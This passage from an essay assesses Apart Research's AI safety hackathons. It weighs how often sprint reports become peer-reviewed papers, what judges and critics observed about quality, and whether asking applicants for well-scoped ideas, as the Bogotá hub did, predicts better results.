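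People can also continue in AI safety work after their hackathon project ends. Apart says that Sami Jawhar got a job at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, largely because of a hackathon project. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo wrote "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", the most upvoted post in *Alignment Jam* (Kran, 2023), a list of forum posts that came out of the early events. Neo later co-authored the TruthfulQA paper and the NeurIPS paper on sandbagging, neither of which began as Neo's own weekend project.

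## How good are the results, and does better scoping improve them?

In its November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research counted 485 hackathon reports and 22 peer-reviewed papers. The ratio of papers to reports, 4.5%, is not the chance that a weekend project becomes a paper.

### Why 22 out of 485 is not a success rate

Some of Apart's papers did not begin as sprint reports. In March 2024, participants at a sprint with METR wrote tasks for testing AI agents. Ten of them joined the Fellowship and worked on five new research projects. Apart Research says NeurIPS workshops had accepted two of these by late 2024. The November appeal lists papers by alumni separately, so the total probably leaves out papers that participants wrote without Apart's help.

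Reports also take time to become published papers. The sandbagging project took about a year and a half to reach the main track of NeurIPS, so even a very good report from the summer of 2025 could hardly have become a conference paper by November.

Apart updates its counts at different times, too:

| Date | Participants | Sprint reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2,100+ | 350+ | 13 |
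| Mid-2025 | 3,500+ | not given | 22 |
| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 485 | 22 |
| October 2026 | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 60+ |

Apart Research gave the figures of 22 papers and 105 fellows in its mid-2025 appeal and repeated them in its November appeal, although it also mentioned several newer acceptances there. The October 2026 figures come from its *About* page, which counts "publications" without specifying how many went through peer review.

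The figure of 485 reports may also have been out of date. Apart's total rose by about 1,200 in the following eleven months, and the sprints of January, June and September 2026 account for only 520 of those. Either other sprints produced the remaining 700 or so, or the November count was already too low.

Following the reports from a single sprint would give a more useful number. Apart Research has come closest to this with its October 2023 sprint on multi-agent safety, where 21 projects led to two NeurIPS workshop papers, or about 10%. But Apart chose that sprint as an example of success, so the average rate is probably lower.

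The ratio also depends on how many teams Apart can support, and Apart says it wants "a wide entry and a narrow exit". In the third quarter of 2024 it had 35 fellows on 11 projects. At that rate, 105 fellows would have worked on about 33 projects, and 22 papers would mean that about two-thirds of those projects produced one. This rough estimate suggests that most projects drop out before the Fellowship rather than during it.

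### What the judges noticed

Most of Apart's published comments are about winning projects, so they are weak evidence about a typical report. Even the winners often had results that might not hold beyond the cases they tested. In December 2022, one team tested whether larger versions of GPT-3 do worse than smaller ones at counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations, and found the effect on one of the three tasks. The judges, Haydn Belfield and Esben Kran, were "curious to see more generality testing". They also thought that the benchmark based on bad training data would be hard to generalize without building a new test for every task.

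Judges raised similar points at the 2024 sprint on AI and democracy. One winning team attacked a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the judge Nina Rimsky suggested trying the attack on other such methods. Another winning team built a tool that identifies misinformation and writes replies to it. Kran called checking the accuracy of those replies an obvious next step, so apparently nobody had measured it before the judging.

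The judges were more forgiving about small samples. A third winning team asked 38 people to tell real public comments from AI-written ones, and Kran praised the sample size but asked for more statistics. If each person answers a yes/no question once, 38 answers give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A sample that size can show that people often fail to spot the fakes, but it is too small to compare two ways of writing them.

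Reproducibility was uneven. A reader of the December 2022 results noted that the code repository for one winning project appeared to be empty. Apart Research had labelled the code "needs updating".

The two judges that December ranked the 11 entries separately and chose the same four winners and the same honorable mention. Such agreement is harder to get with hundreds of entries. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of the 234 entries to a September 2026 sprint on responding to AI incidents. Apart estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, so judging every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours. Schipper wrote down what to look for before reading seven reports in one evening, but a script later showed that Schipper's standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level along the way. A report's score may therefore depend partly on when the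 judge reads it.

The organizers of the January 2026 manipulation sprint did not guarantee written feedback, citing the high number of submissions, although Schipper's instructions in September still asked for it.

### Criticisms and Apart's replies

Few people have publicly criticized the quality of sprint research. The 2025 forum discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* is almost entirely about money. The clearest doubts come from two people who supported Apart's 2023 appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects.

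One was Renan Araujo, who had run an Apart hackathon on AI governance for about 30 people. Araujo gave money because the events find talented people, but was "less sure" about the quality of the output and wanted someone with more technical expertise to assess it. Araujo also wondered whether Apart overemphasized publishing work that might not be very good, but recognized that peer review brings outside criticism. Kran replied that judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how short the event was, which is a modest claim. Kran also pointed to peer review, but only a few projects reach that stage.

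The other was Yashvardhan Sharma, who wanted Apart to support teams after the weekend so that the best ideas "don't just fizzle out", and to track participants' careers. Kran pointed to the programme that became the Fellowship, but told Apart Research's supporters that Apart hadn't had the capacity to track everyone. In November 2025, Apart said it was still working on tracking. It says it deliberately takes only a few teams further after the weekend.

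Another concern is that judges with 20 minutes per report may reward good presentation over good evidence. This is an inference from how sprints work, not a complaint from a named critic of Apart. Apart's scoring partly guards against it by including rigor, and the Studio gives Apart a second look at the strongest teams.

When more than 200 teams work on related questions over the same weekend, some will probably also duplicate each other's experiments. Apart's mid-2025 appeal lists "diminishing returns on novelty" among the risks to its hackathons. Apart responds by staying in contact with AI companies and safety organisations and updating its topics as the field changes.

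Sometimes a partner wants many small, similar contributions. The METR sprint produced 230 ideas for tests, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working versions. METR had a standard format and a use for each piece, so a participant could contribute something useful without answering a whole research question. Having an idea was also much easier than finishing one, with about one working test for every eight ideas.

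AI-written reports are a newer problem. A language model can turn weak results into eight fluent pages, and a judge may not have time to find out whether the team understands what it submitted. Apart didn't discuss this in its appeals from 2023 to 2025.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, limited every author to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and attributes part of the growth to AI tools. Quality was also a reason. According to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", which slice one study into several. Rejected papers count toward the limit.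 Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The complaint about thin papers also applies to sprint teams, even though most will never write two papers a month. One claim tested on one model can be a good pilot experiment and still be too little for a paper. A team that narrowed its question to fit a weekend will often have to widen it, with more models or another dataset, before posting the result as a paper.

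### Pilots and people

Apart's main answer to doubts about quality is that a sprint is meant to produce pilot experiments and find people who are good at research. That is a fair reply to the complaint that reports are thin, as long as nobody presents a pilot as a finished result. It doesn't excuse a pilot that measures the wrong thing, because a larger study built on it would repeat the mistake.

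The claim about finding people is harder to assess because Apart has good individual stories but no comparison with similar people who never attended a sprint, some of whom would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. In November 2025, Apart counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. One example is Cameron Tice, who led the sandbagging project and later founded a research organisation.

Participants rate the events highly. In Apart's late 2024 figures, they rated their likelihood of recommending a sprint at 8.9 out of 10 on average, but its influence on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety at only 5.7. At the Bogotá hub in June 2026, the average recommendation score was 9.3. Nine of the 16 people who answered said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and five more planned to when they had the resources.

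Only about half of the Bogotá participants answered that survey, and those who enjoyed the event most may have been the most likely to reply. Intentions also poorly predict what happens later, according to the study of five teams in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*. None of these surveys measures the quality of the research.

### Does a well-scoped idea do better?

The most direct evidence on scoping comes from the Bogotá hub, where Gelves asked applicants for project ideas that were "concrete and feasible to tackle over a weekend". Gelves says the answers predict the quality of submissions better than credentials do, and recommends that other organizers ask "what do you want to build?" The longer wording is probably better, because the shorter one invites the product ideas that mentors in Mexico had to redirect.

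Six of Bogotá's 11 projects finished in the top 20% of the 216 entries, compared with about two expected by chance. If every project had a 20% chance of placing there, the probability of at least six doing so would be about 1.2%. But there were 17 hubs, and people naturally write about the one that did best. The chance that at least one of the 17 would do this well by luck could be as high as 17 × 1.2%, or about 20%.

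| Hub | Projects | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 |
| New Delhi | 21 | 2 |
| Mérida and Guadalajara | 14 | 1 |
| All hubs except Bogotá | 118 | 24 |

The other 16 hubs together placed almost exactly a fifth of their projects in the top 20%. São Paulo placed three of its six projects there. As far as Gelves knows, the other hubs used Apart's standard registration, without Bogotá's extra question. Six projects are too few to say much about São Paulo, but its result shows that a hub can do well without that question.

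Even if Bogotá's result wasn't luck, the question may not have caused it. Gelves accepted about 60 of 179 applicants, weighed their credentials as well as their answers, and gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. Only 33 came and 25 submitted a report, so the least committed had already dropped out. The hub also had nine mentors and a house where people could work day and night. If different judges scored different regions, a generous panel could have helped too.

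Gelves published no data on the claim about prediction. Testing it would require a score for each applicant's answer, a measure of their credentials and the judges' score for the project they submitted. The hub also used the answers to choose participants, so it had few people with vague plans to compare with the others.

The Mexican hubs did much worse. AI Safety México counts 19 projects, including those of remote participants, with one in the top 20% and four in the top half. We would expect nine or ten in the top half by chance, and the probability of four or fewer is about 1%. Mexico's result is therefore about as surprising as Bogotá's, in the opposite direction. Gelves lists only 14 projects for Mérida and Guadalajara, probably because that table uses the locations that teams reported.

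The Mexican teams ranked low even though mentors helped them scope their projects, which is some evidence that such help isn't enough by itself. But none of the participants had previous research experience in AI safety, and they might have done even worse without the mentors. Despite the low average, one of the Mexican projects won a place in Apart's Fellowship.

The comparison may reflect that people do better when they arrive with a workable question than when they have to find one on Friday evening. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that a hub gets better projects when it picks a third of its applicants. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* also advises teams to refine their idea beforehand and check it with potential users, but this advice is meant to help projects continue after the event, not to raise their scores.

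Apart may soon be able to separate the two explanations. The sign-up form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), held in November, asked people what they would investigate or build and how they would approach it. It also asked about their experience in AI safety. Somebody could rate the project ideas for concreteness without seeing the final reports, then check whether people with more concrete plans got higher scores than others with similar experience. Both questions were optional, so people who skipped them might differ from those who answered.
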